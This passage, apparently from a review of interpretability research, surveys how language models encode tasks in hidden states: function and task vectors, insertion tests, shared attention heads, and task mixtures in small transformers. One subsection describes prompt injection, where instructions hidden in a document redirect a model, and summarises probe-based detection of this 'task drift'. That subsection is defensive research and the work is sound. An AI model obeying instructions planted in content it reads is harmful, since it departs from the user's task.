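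To find the heads for a task, researchers first average each attention head's output over prompts that the model answers correctly. They then run a prompt with no useful task information, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If the task is given through examples, the uninformative prompt contains examples with shuffled answers. If it is given through an instruction, they replace the instruction with random tokens, unrelated text or an instruction for a different task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect across tasks.

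The method works for instructions. Adding the vector to the hidden states of a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the vectors for instructions and the vectors for examples came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and only four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average, about a tenth of the observed overlap.

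Davidson and colleagues also found that adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from the larger size of the addition. Another test combined the heads selected using one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, with the average outputs from the other kind. Instruction heads did better with outputs from examples than example heads did with outputs from instructions. So the heads that matter for instructions also seem to contribute slightly to learning from examples, and a cut-off at 20 heads would hide some of this overlap.

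Instruction vectors depend more on later training than example vectors do. Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo-2-7B from successive training stages. Example vectors already worked in the base model, while instruction vectors improved after supervised finetuning and again after preference tuning. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little. In three of the base models they tested, a vector from the tuned version raised accuracy substantially, so a base model can respond to the tuned version's task information even when its own instruction vector is weak.

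Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, are more favourable to the idea that instructions and examples share a task representation. They used the output matrix to translate each head's output into words, and looked for heads whose words describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 gives words such as "cities" for the capital task, whether the prompt contains an instruction or examples. It gives "companies" for prompts that ask who makes a product. Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads.

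This percentage depends on a lenient definition. A head counts for one kind of prompt if, in at least 10% of those prompts, at least one of its top ten words is on a list of task words. With instructions, a head could also meet this definition by copying a word from the prompt, since "The capital city of Japan is" already contains "city". Copying cannot explain the same output when the prompt contains only country names and their capitals.

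Yang and colleagues then inserted the average outputs of these heads into prompts such as "Japan:", which contain no task information. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help. The insertions restored 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task. For tasks near 10%, the model must convey most of the task information in some other way.

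Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly, than prompts it got wrong. Replacing those heads' outputs in failed prompts with a scaled-up average from successful ones corrected some of the errors. Two wordings of an instruction may therefore activate the same heads and still produce different answers, because one activates them too weakly.

Davidson and colleagues select heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues select them by the words the heads produce, so both results can hold in the same model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation. Yan and colleagues, whose geometry study applies more broadly, caution that researchers rarely check whether such mechanistic findings extend beyond the models studied.

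Neither result shows whether the complete hidden states group by task across the two kinds of prompt. The shared heads would make the states for one task more similar, while the other heads would separate them by format. One could test this by giving both kinds of prompt the same final input, such as "France", and counting how often a state's nearest neighbour from the other format has the same task.

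### Detecting an injected instruction

A change of task within one prompt has practical consequences. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document or web page that a language model reads on a user's behalf, and the model may carry it out. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call a departure from the user's task "task drift" and try to detect it from hidden states. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

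$$\Delta^{\ell} = h^{\ell}(\text{user's task and document}) - h^{\ell}(\text{user's task alone}),$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at the last token. In most of the experiments, the prompt ends by asking the model to list the requests it is going to carry out, which keeps the final words the same in both cases. A linear probe then predicts from $\Delta^{\ell}$ whether the document contains an instruction.

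They trained the probes on ordinary questions and commands, then tested them on kinds of injection absent from the training data, such as programming tasks and attempts to bypass safety rules. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a random document with an injected instruction scores higher than a random clean one.

| Model and test | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
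|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, clean texts contain the same questions | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.994 |

The bottom row is the most useful test because both sets of documents contained the same questions. One set addressed them to the model ("please answer"), while the clean set included them as part of the text, followed by their answers. The probe could barely separate the two sets in the early layers but did so almost perfectly from layer 15 onward. In the later layers, it must therefore detect more than the topic or the presence of a question, though it may only need a phrase such as "please answer".

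It is less clear whether such probes detect a change of task. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe that outputs a distance between the two states, and the distances were comparable for injections that the models carried out and injections that they ignored. A large distance therefore means that the model has read an instruction in the document, but the model may still be doing what the user asked.

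Another experiment suggests that the states also reflect how the model treats an instruction. Mixtral 8x7B had to summarise chat conversations, which naturally contain many requests. With a prompt that only described the text as a conversation, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. The average fell to 0.54 with a prompt that strongly told the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation. The conversations were the same, so their wording alone cannot explain the drop.

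The probe also works less well on sufficiently unfamiliar material. The Phi-3 14B probe scored 0.934 on a private collection of about 13,000 examples with longer documents, several languages and subtler injections. Retraining it on similar data raised the score to 0.989. The probe only separates documents with an instruction from documents without one, so it needs only one direction along which to compare them, and the injected tasks need not form their own clusters. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that it is still unclear what the hidden states capture, and that success in early layers may point to structural features of the text.

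## Task vectors and what the model does with them

Testing whether a model uses the task information in its hidden states requires changing those states, which clustering scores and probes don't do. In an insertion test, the experimenter copies a hidden state from a prompt that specifies a task into a prompt that doesn't, and checks whether the model now carries out the task. If it does, the copied state is a task vector, meaning a vector in hidden-state space that encodes a task.

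### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

Hendel and colleagues built the test in 2023 for prompts made of examples. For the capital task, it has these steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with examples and a dummy query, such as "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Peru →".
2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow after some layer $L$.
3. Run the model on "France →", with no examples.
4. After layer $L$, replace the arrow's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers continue.
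5. Check whether the next token is "Paris".

The dummy query keeps the answer out of the saved state. If the first prompt ended with "France", the arrow's state might already contain "Paris", and a correct answer wouldn't show that the state encodes the task. The researchers also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but performance was poor. The second prompt has no examples because the later layers could get the task from them directly.

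The choice of layer matters too. In the earliest layers the arrow's state presumably contains little information from the examples, and in the last layers it mostly predicts the capital of Peru. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer $L$ using separate development data. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. With the inserted state, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or insertion, they reached only 10% to 20%.

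A model might respond to an inserted state only when the prompt contains no examples. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task and inserted the task vector of another task that takes the same inputs.

| Task in the examples | Inserted task | Accuracy on the first task, no insertion | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
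| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly carried out the inserted task, even though its later layers could still attend to examples of the other task. The experiment covered only three pairs of tasks, but the result fits the translation experiments of Sia and colleagues, in which models no longer needed the examples after the middle layers.

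The same vectors also group by task. Hendel and colleagues made 50 task vectors per task with LLaMA 7B, varying both the examples and the dummy query. A t-SNE plot shows a distinct cluster for each task. Distances between the original vectors, which t-SNE can't distort, were also smaller within tasks than between them. This is the closest the experiment comes to linking the clusters to what the model uses, because the vectors that cluster are the ones that make the model perform the task when inserted.

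However, the vectors contain more than a task label. When the researchers used LLaMA 13B's output matrix to translate the capital vector into words, the top ten included "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". An inserted vector could therefore work partly by making a set of answers more likely, with the query determining which one the model outputs.

### Adding the outputs of selected heads

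Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed a second construction at about the same time, the function vectors that Davidson and colleagues later extended to instructions. For task $t$, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ of a selected set $\mathcal{A}$ of attention heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}.$$

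The set contains only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and is the same for every task. Most of these heads are in the early-middle layers, and at the end of the prompt they attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

The two methods also insert their vectors differently. Hendel and colleagues replace the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the new prompt with the saved state, whereas Todd and colleagues add $v_t$ to $h$. Only addition keeps what the new prompt contributed to that state. A saved hidden state also contains everything the earlier layers wrote at that position, including traces of the dummy query. Averaging over many queries removes most of those traces from a function vector, and selecting the heads removes much of the other content.

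To test whether the selection helps, Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the full hidden states. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks in GPT-J, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

| What they added | Examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

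Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state instead of adding to it, and they searched for the best layer, so the low score for average hidden states does not contradict their findings. The difference shows that two reasonable ways of inserting similar information can give very different results. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%.

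Function vectors also work in prompts unlike those they came from. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x in 0.3% of cases, and adding the antonym vector raised this to 67.7%. In prompts that used 20 other example formats but contained no examples, adding a function vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely.

Two results suggest that the vector starts a computation in the later layers instead of adding the answer itself. First, its effect drops sharply when it is added at a late layer. Second, although function vectors often encode the set of likely answers, Todd and colleagues found that a vector rebuilt from the top answer words alone could not fully replace the original.

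The exact choice of heads may matter less than Todd and colleagues' search implies. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs deviate from a predicted average, and inserts only the deviations. On language tasks, the two methods shared only two of ten heads, yet vectors from the two sets had broadly similar scores. A model could therefore carry the same task information in several partly redundant sets of heads.

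### Insertion in small models trained from scratch

Pretrained models have seen arrows, lists and word pairs in great quantity, so their task vectors might depend on habits learned from such text. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for task vectors in small GPT-2-type models that had trained on nothing but artificial tasks. (This is a different team from the one that studied shared heads for instructions and examples.)

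The main task is linear regression. Each prompt has its own vector $w$ of six numbers, which defines the task and isn't shown to the model. The model has to predict $y = w \cdot x$ for a new input $x$ after seeing up to 63 examples. The researchers draw $w$ from around one of six centres, the first being (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The model has three layers, four attention heads and hidden states of 64 numbers, and it trained on 76.8 million prompts.

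Every prompt begins with a placeholder token. For the insertion test, the researchers copy the hidden state at an example's output $y_i$ onto the placeholder in a prompt that otherwise contains only the new input. They don't need a dummy query because the causal mask already prevents later inputs from affecting the state at $y_i$.

With the inserted state, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. These numbers also show how specific the information is. A prediction based on an estimate $\hat{w}$ has an expected error of $\mathbb{E}\lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert^2$. If each number in $w$ varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 1/4, using the overall average of $w$ gives an error of

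$$1 + \tfrac{6}{16} - \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 1.21,$$

which matches the reported figure. (The paper gives 1/4 as the variance, but that would make it 2.3.) A model that knew only which of the six centres $w$ came from would have an error of $6/16 = 0.375$. The inserted state did better than that, so it must have contained some information about the individual task as well as its family.

The clusters are less clear than one would expect from the error. The researchers plotted the states at the output tokens along their main directions of variation, using three tasks located exactly at three of the centres. Clusters appeared after the second layer, also the layer from which insertion worked best, but they overlapped considerably.

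This overlap may explain why inserting a state from a single prompt worked no better than guessing. The headline error of 0.25 required 50 prompts with the same $w$, whose states the researchers presumably averaged. If each state is its task's mean plus independent noise, averaging 50 of them reduces the variance of the noise to 2% of its original value. The mean of each cluster would then contain the task information, but most individual states would be too noisy for the later layers to use it.

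### Formats and depths at which insertion fails

Inserting a task vector worked only when inputs and outputs alternated directly after the placeholder. Yang and colleagues also trained models on prompts with an arrow between each input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' experiments. With these prompts, none of four methods of extracting a task vector did better than guessing, and the states at the arrow were almost identical for different tasks. The researchers suspect that pretrained models have learned from text to summarise the task at an arrow. In the small models, where inputs and outputs always occupy the same positions, the arrow does not have this role and may just provide extra computation.

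Task vectors were also weaker in deeper models. With six-number inputs, no single layer of the five-layer and six-layer models gave consistently useful vectors, and performance after insertion looked random. In eight-layer models, performance after insertion was nearly random on all three kinds of task studied. These models could still learn from examples, but they did not keep the task in one state that an experimenter could copy.

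Linear regression shows how a model can do without such a state. The least-squares prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = x^\top \Big( \sum_j x_j x_j^\top \Big)^{-1} \sum_i x_i y_i.$$

A model can compute this expression by first working out the sum on the right, then multiplying by the inverse to get an estimate of $w$, and storing that estimate as a task vector. The expression also equals $\sum_i c_i y_i$, a weighted sum of the example outputs, where $c_i = x^\top (\sum_j x_j x_j^\top)^{-1} x_i$ depends only on the inputs. A model that computes the weights $c_i$ never has to represent $w$. Yang and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism, but they suggest that deeper models approximate the least-squares solution directly in this general way.

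Two further experiments fit that explanation. Wider hidden states made task vectors less clear in regression but clearer in a task on discrete tokens, where a direct shortcut is harder to learn. In that task, the model had to infer which of nine arithmetic rules applied. The researchers also restricted attention to the nearest three, five or seven tokens, so the model had to carry forward a summary of distant examples it could no longer attend to. Task vectors became more stable, while accuracy from examples fell slightly.

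All these results describe finished models. "Emergence" in the paper refers to task vectors appearing in models without language pretraining, and its curves plot results against the number of examples in a prompt, not training steps. When Yang and colleagues report that task vectors are clearest just before the loss levels off, they mean the loss as the prompt gets longer. In several models the vectors were clearest at around the fourth example and then faded. The results therefore don't show when task vectors form during training. Han and colleagues' regression experiments, which swapped states at successive points in training, remain the better evidence on that. Yang and colleagues also tried an additional training loss that rewards successful insertion, which is relevant to whether task vectors help the model generalise.

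### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like one artificial example, made by blending the real ones. If the examples are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the blend is

$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i.$$

They derive this for transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, on regression problems whose inputs and outputs are both vectors. They show that such a model can combine the examples in this way at the arrow tokens. In a real language model, they found that the last arrow drew broadly on all the example outputs just before the layer where insertion works best. Changing later examples also altered the task vector more than changing earlier ones, as the theory predicts for a causal model.

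With only the blended example to learn from, the best one-layer model of this kind predicts

$$\hat{y} \propto y_{\text{tv}} \, (x_{\text{tv}} \cdot x),$$

so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector $y_{\text{tv}}$. In matrix terms, the model can only apply a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix cannot handle a task that runs in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case letters to lower case. Mapping $x$ to $y$ requires $y$ to be a multiple of $y_{\text{tv}}$, and mapping $y$ back to $x$ requires the same of $x$. So $y = \lambda x$ for some number $\lambda$, and going there and back multiplies $x$ by $\lambda^2$, which must equal 1. The only two-way tasks left are those with $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

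Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt.

| Two-way task | Insertion, first direction only | Insertion, reverse only | Examples, both directions | Insertion, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present and gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
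| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

For upper and lower case, the model usually produced the right letter after insertion but could not select the correct case. Insertion worked much better for copying (0.98) and for antonyms (0.73, compared with 0.83 with examples). The researchers treat these two tasks as the exceptions that the theory allows, and they treat an antonym as roughly the negative of a word.

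The failure on two-way tasks is clear for letters but less clear for translation, where the model also did poorly with the examples in its prompt. The rank-one explanation is more doubtful, because taken literally it would also rule out ordinary tasks. "Paris" and "Tokyo" are hardly multiples of one vector, yet insertion works well for capitals, probably because the model's weights already contain the facts and the task vector only has to trigger their recall. The failure may also have a simpler cause. If the dummy query was a lower-case letter, the saved state may already have specified upper-case output, which would be right for about half of the new queries. Checking whether the errors depend on the dummy query would help distinguish the two explanations.

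Comparing a task vector to a single example also understates what the vector can do. In Llama-13B, one vector made from ten examples gave 85.2% accuracy on linguistic tasks, compared with 56.2% for one real example. On translation, the vector gave 73.5% and the example 57.8%. The two were about equal on factual tasks.

Dong and colleagues also inserted several vectors at once, replacing the state at each arrow in a four-example prompt with a vector from a different set of examples. Accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with the untouched prompt, 70.4% when they replaced only the state at the last arrow, and 72.5% when they replaced the state at every arrow. The gain is modest, but it supports the view that the model normally draws on more than one position.

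### When and where task vectors form in a prompt

Li and colleagues found that few format tokens other than the colon before the answer have states that transfer the task. They call the colon's representation "just-in-time" because it forms where the model is about to use it and then fades until the next answer.

The colon's state gathers evidence from the whole prompt. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy, and this accuracy rose roughly in parallel with the accuracy the model achieved when given the examples directly. The other two tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples, the Gemma models improved substantially at both, but inserted vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which one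 state at one layer may not contain.

Task vectors are similarly limited when an answer has several parts. In one task, the model has to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so the answer to "upper, Greece, artists" is "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector from the colon typically restored only the first part. Copying the colon's state to a later comma left accuracy on the next part at 0.4% or less. Copying the state from the matching comma raised it to between 20% and 46%, depending on the model, still below the results for single tasks. The researchers conclude that the full information for a later part is probably spread over the colon and the commas.

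The distinction between tokens that identify a task and tokens that transfer it is not absolute. Some states from the colon after the question marker, before the query appears, partly restored the task when copied to the final colon. A probe trained only on the other format tokens also identified simple tasks perfectly at the final colon, and tasks that rearrange lists about 75% to 80% of the time. So the information that identifies a task is still present when the transferable state forms, but the two overlap only partly. The 20 main directions in which the transferable states vary contained 40% to 60% of the probe's direction for simple tasks and 10% to 25% for list tasks.

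Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found a similar division between detecting a task and executing it in Gemma-1 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Directions they called task-detection features were active almost exclusively on the outputs of the examples, where the model has just processed an instance of the task. Task-execution features were active mainly on the arrows, and adding one to a prompt without examples improved performance on its task. Removing the detection features substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution features in most tasks, which is better evidence than a probe that the two stages are connected.

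The features also show why task clusters can lie close together. Translation tasks shared a general translation feature and encoded the language separately, so their task vectors had some content in common.

### What an insertion says about clusters

A successful insertion shows that one state contains enough information for the later layers to carry out the task. It doesn't show that the states for that task lie close together. If each prompt encoded the capital task differently and the later layers could read every encoding, inserting any one of the states would still succeed, however scattered the states were.

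Inserting an average is more informative. If the codes for a task were scattered, their average would probably be a vector the later layers couldn't use, so the success of averaged vectors suggests that prompts for one task share a component. That component can still be small compared with the differences between prompts. In Yang and colleagues' model, averages worked where single states failed, even though the clusters overlapped. An averaged task vector can therefore work even when the silhouette score is low.

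A task's cluster need not stay together when the prompt format changes. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal. They also found attention heads whose outputs represent a concept in much the same way in both formats, but these were not the heads that drive the model's answers. The part of a hidden state that groups most neatly by concept may therefore have little to do with how the model performs the task.

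A failed insertion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Li and colleagues could transfer tasks in Gemma 3 by replacing states but failed to do so with function vectors, perhaps because of how these models scale their hidden states. The models evidently had the task information in both cases. Their task vectors also formed distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot of all the tasks, apparently including the counting tasks that transferred poorly. In some Qwen3 models, the task vectors became more spread out as the number of examples grew, yet the tasks still transferred, so tighter grouping isn't always a sign of a more usable state.

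A better way to test whether the model uses the clusters is to move a state from one cluster to another, as Han and colleagues did with their swaps. In Wu and Varshney's model, an experimenter could take the state for a task 2 prompt that ends in B and shift it toward task 1 by adding the difference between the two tasks' average states, which would leave the input in place. The result would count as evidence only if the probability of C, task 1's answer for B, rose by more than the probabilities of task 1's other answers, F, H, A and K. Otherwise, the shift might only have made all of task 1's answers more likely.

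## Mixtures of known tasks, and tasks outside the training set

Inserting a task vector moves a hidden state to a single task. But a prompt may fit several tasks, and the best prediction is then a weighted mixture of the predictions for each task. Yan and colleagues studied whether the hidden states of small transformers take intermediate positions in such cases, and where the states go when the task was not in the training data.

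### Dice, regression and Markov chains

Each of their training sequences comes from a hidden source that stays the same throughout. They trained separate models on three kinds of source.

| Data | What defines a task | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | The probability of each face | The next roll |
| Regression | A vector $w$ | $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, for a new input $x$ |
| Markov chains | For each token, the probabilities of the token after it | The next token |

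The sequences contain no instructions or labels, so a model can infer the task only from the rolls, number pairs or tokens it has processed so far. The dice and Markov models have six layers, the regression model has 16, and all have 128-dimensional hidden states. The basic version of each experiment uses three tasks.

To find the task vector of task $k$, the researchers average the hidden states near the end of its sequences, where the evidence has made the task almost certain. They then subtract the average over all $K$ tasks:

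$$\theta_k = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{task } k] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{task } j].$$

Their hypothesis is that the hidden state at position $t$ has the form

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean state at that position, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token $s_t$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Under the hypothesis, they are close to the posterior probability of each task given the sequence so far.

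### Two dice and three rolls

Suppose there are only two dice, equally common. Die A lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces a tenth of the time, while die B is fair. The rolls are 6, 2 and 6.

| Rolls so far | Probability with die A | Probability with die B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.75 |
| 6, 2 | 1/20 | 1/36 | 0.64 |
| 6, 2, 6 | 1/40 | 1/216 | 0.84 |

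The posterior for A is its probability divided by the sum of both. After the third roll, the hidden state should be about

$$\mu + 0.84\,\theta_A + 0.16\,\theta_B + \nu_6.$$

Leaving aside the mean and the token term, this is a point on the line between the two task vectors, 84% of the way from B to A. The corresponding predicted probability of another six is $0.84 \times \tfrac12 + 0.16 \times \tfrac16 \approx 0.45$. The rolls 6, 6, 2 would give the same point on the line, but with the token term for a two.

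A state that lies between two clusters can reflect ambiguous evidence. A three-roll sequence with exactly one six has a posterior of 0.52 for die A, so its state belongs near the midpoint. About 38% of three-roll sequences from die A and about 35% of those from die B contain exactly one six. Guessing the likelier die from the exact posterior would be right 73% of the time, and grouping the sequences by those guesses would give an ARI of 0.21. A model can therefore get a low clustering score on short sequences even if it infers the task as well as the evidence allows.

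Longer sequences would help to distinguish uncertainty from poor grouping, because states that are midway between clusters due to uncertainty should move towards the task vectors as the sequence grows. This kind of uncertainty is less likely with Wu and Varshney's instructions, since each one belongs to a single task. A state midway between clusters in their model would more likely mean that the model had not yet learned to identify that instruction.

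### How well the mixture fits

At the end of a sequence, the task and the current token together explain nearly all the variance in the hidden states. At most 2.5% is unexplained for dice and 8.4% for regression, similar to the Markov result described earlier. The unexplained share is larger near the start of a sequence, when the task is still uncertain.

The mixture formula also fits well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance it accounts for) close to 1 in most layers and at most positions. However, much of that comes from the mean and the token term. Yan and colleagues tested this in the fourth of the Markov model's six layers, where the formula had an $R^2$ of 0.90, and still had 0.58 when they replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length.

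The weights are a stricter test. In the same layer, they accounted for 98% of the variation in the true posterior, compared with 16% for random vectors. The task with the largest weight was the most probable task at every position tested.

The researchers also recovered the task vectors without using task labels. They reduced the states to their main directions of variation and ran k-means, and every cluster contained sequences from only one task. When the training data included 64 additional tasks, clustering without accounting for the current token gave the most probable task at only 51% of positions, compared with 99% when the researchers first accounted for it. Differences between current tokens can therefore hide task structure in the states.

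In the last two layers of the Markov model, the fit of the mixture formula drops to 0.60 and 0.52, and the task and the token become entangled. This probably happens because the next token in a Markov chain depends on the task and the current token in combination, so a state that encodes the prediction can't be a simple sum of a task part and a token part. It hardly happens for dice, where the next roll doesn't depend on the current one. Yan and colleagues found that the model's output scores accounted for essentially all of the late entanglement. After they accounted for the token and the output scores, the task label explained about 70% of the remaining variance in the third and fourth layers, but only 42% in the last.

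To test whether the model uses the mixture, the researchers replaced the part of the state that lies in the task subspace (the directions spanned by the task vectors) with a randomly chosen mixture and left the rest unchanged. If the model uses the mixture's weights, its output should move towards the tasks' predictions mixed with those same weights. They measured the remaining difference between the output and this mixture of predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

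| Data | Measure of error | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression | Root mean squared error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

In the Markov experiment, steering to the full mixture of tasks left a KL divergence of 0.062, compared with 0.092 for steering to the likeliest task alone. The positions of the individual task vectors also matter, because when the researchers kept the same plane but assigned every vector to the wrong task, the divergence was 0.198, only slightly better than no steering. These results are good evidence that the model uses intermediate positions as mixtures instead of selecting only the likeliest task, at least in small models with three tasks.

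### A task that no mixture can describe

Suppose the model has trained only on dice A and B, and a new die lands on six twice in 100 rolls. Any mixture of A and B puts the probability of a six between 1/6 and 1/2. The posterior moves almost entirely to B, so the prediction stays near 1/6 however long the sequence becomes.

A model could instead estimate the probabilities from the rolls. If all possible dice are equally likely in advance, the best estimate for face $a$ after $t$ rolls is

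$$\frac{n_a + 1}{t + V},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times face $a$ has come up and $V$ is the number of faces. For the new die, this gives $3/106 \approx 0.03$. The equivalent for Markov chains counts how often each token follows the current one. For regression it is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate of $w$ towards zero.

Yan and colleagues call the first method Bayesian task retrieval and the second extrapolative task learning. This resembles the distinction between recognising a task and learning a new mapping, but here both methods have exact formulas, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with each.

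### How the number of training tasks matters

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained models on regression problems with eight-number inputs, varied the number of training tasks, and tested the models on new tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the models performed like the best possible predictor for those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they began to outperform that predictor on new tasks and came closer to ridge regression.

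The model's behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks brought the model closer to retrieval below the threshold, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though retrieval would have given a lower training loss. The models that could solve new tasks had therefore not fully minimised their training loss. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider hidden states raised it.

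The general solution can also be temporary. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) report that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and later specialise in those tasks. The researchers attribute the change to a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, and their measurements of model complexity support this explanation.

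Yan and colleagues studied models that might need both retrieval and extrapolation. Three major tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. The models stayed closer to retrieval when there were few minor tasks, but moved towards extrapolation during training when there were many. In the Markov experiment, this change occurred at about 150 minor tasks. The more minor tasks there were, the earlier in training the models moved towards extrapolation.

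This direction of change seems to conflict with Carroll and colleagues' finding that their models went from the general solution to the specialised one. But the general solution can also be temporary in Yan and colleagues' experiment, over a limited range of task numbers. When they trained the Markov models for 100,000 steps instead of 30,000, the transition moved from about 150 minor tasks to about 360. A model with 250 minor tasks would therefore be closer to extrapolation after the shorter training and closer to retrieval after the longer training.

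### Number of tasks or data per task

When minor tasks make up a fixed 10% of the data, adding more of them also leaves fewer sequences for each. To separate the two effects, Yan and colleagues increased the minor tasks' total share along with their number. The table shows the results for Markov chains. The sequence counts are calculated from 30,000 training steps with 128 sequences each, and a negative score means the model is closer to retrieval.

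| Minor tasks | Their share of the data | Sequences per minor task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10% | 6,000 | −1.45 |
| 256 | 10% | 1,500 | +0.90 |
| 1,024 | 10% | 375 | +2.99 |
| 256 | 40% | 6,000 | −0.56 |
| 1,024 | 80% | 3,000 | +1.75 |

The clearest comparison is between the two rows with 256 minor tasks, where the model extrapolates with 1,500 sequences per task and retrieves with 6,000. The model can apparently learn the tasks individually when it has enough data on each one, and otherwise needs a method that works for any task.

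The researchers conclude that the shrinking data per task, not the number of tasks, drives the transition. The role of data per task is well supported. It is less certain that the number of tasks has no effect, because going from 64 to 256 tasks at 6,000 sequences each still moved the score from −1.45 to −0.56. They could not extend this comparison to 1,024 tasks because the minor tasks would have needed 160% of the data. The run with an 80% share changed both the number of tasks and the data per task, so it can't separate their effects.

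Model capacity also affects where the transition happens. It came at about 32 minor tasks when hidden states had 32 numbers, and at about 390 when they had 512. Wider models can presumably store more individual tasks, but the transition occurred at every width tested.

### Why new tasks need other directions

The task vectors of the three major tasks add up to zero, so they span only a plane. Yan and colleagues prove that hidden states near such a low-dimensional subspace cannot support accurate predictions for a wide enough range of tasks.

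The argument is about space. A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently. If each could take ten distinguishable values, there would be 100,000 different dice, while a bounded region of a plane has room for only about 100 points at the same relative spacing. Different predictions require different states, and the layers that follow can magnify small differences only to a limited extent. Some states must therefore leave the plane. In simplified form, the greatest distance of any state from the task subspace is at least

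$$\frac{c - \delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d_0/k} - 1}.$$

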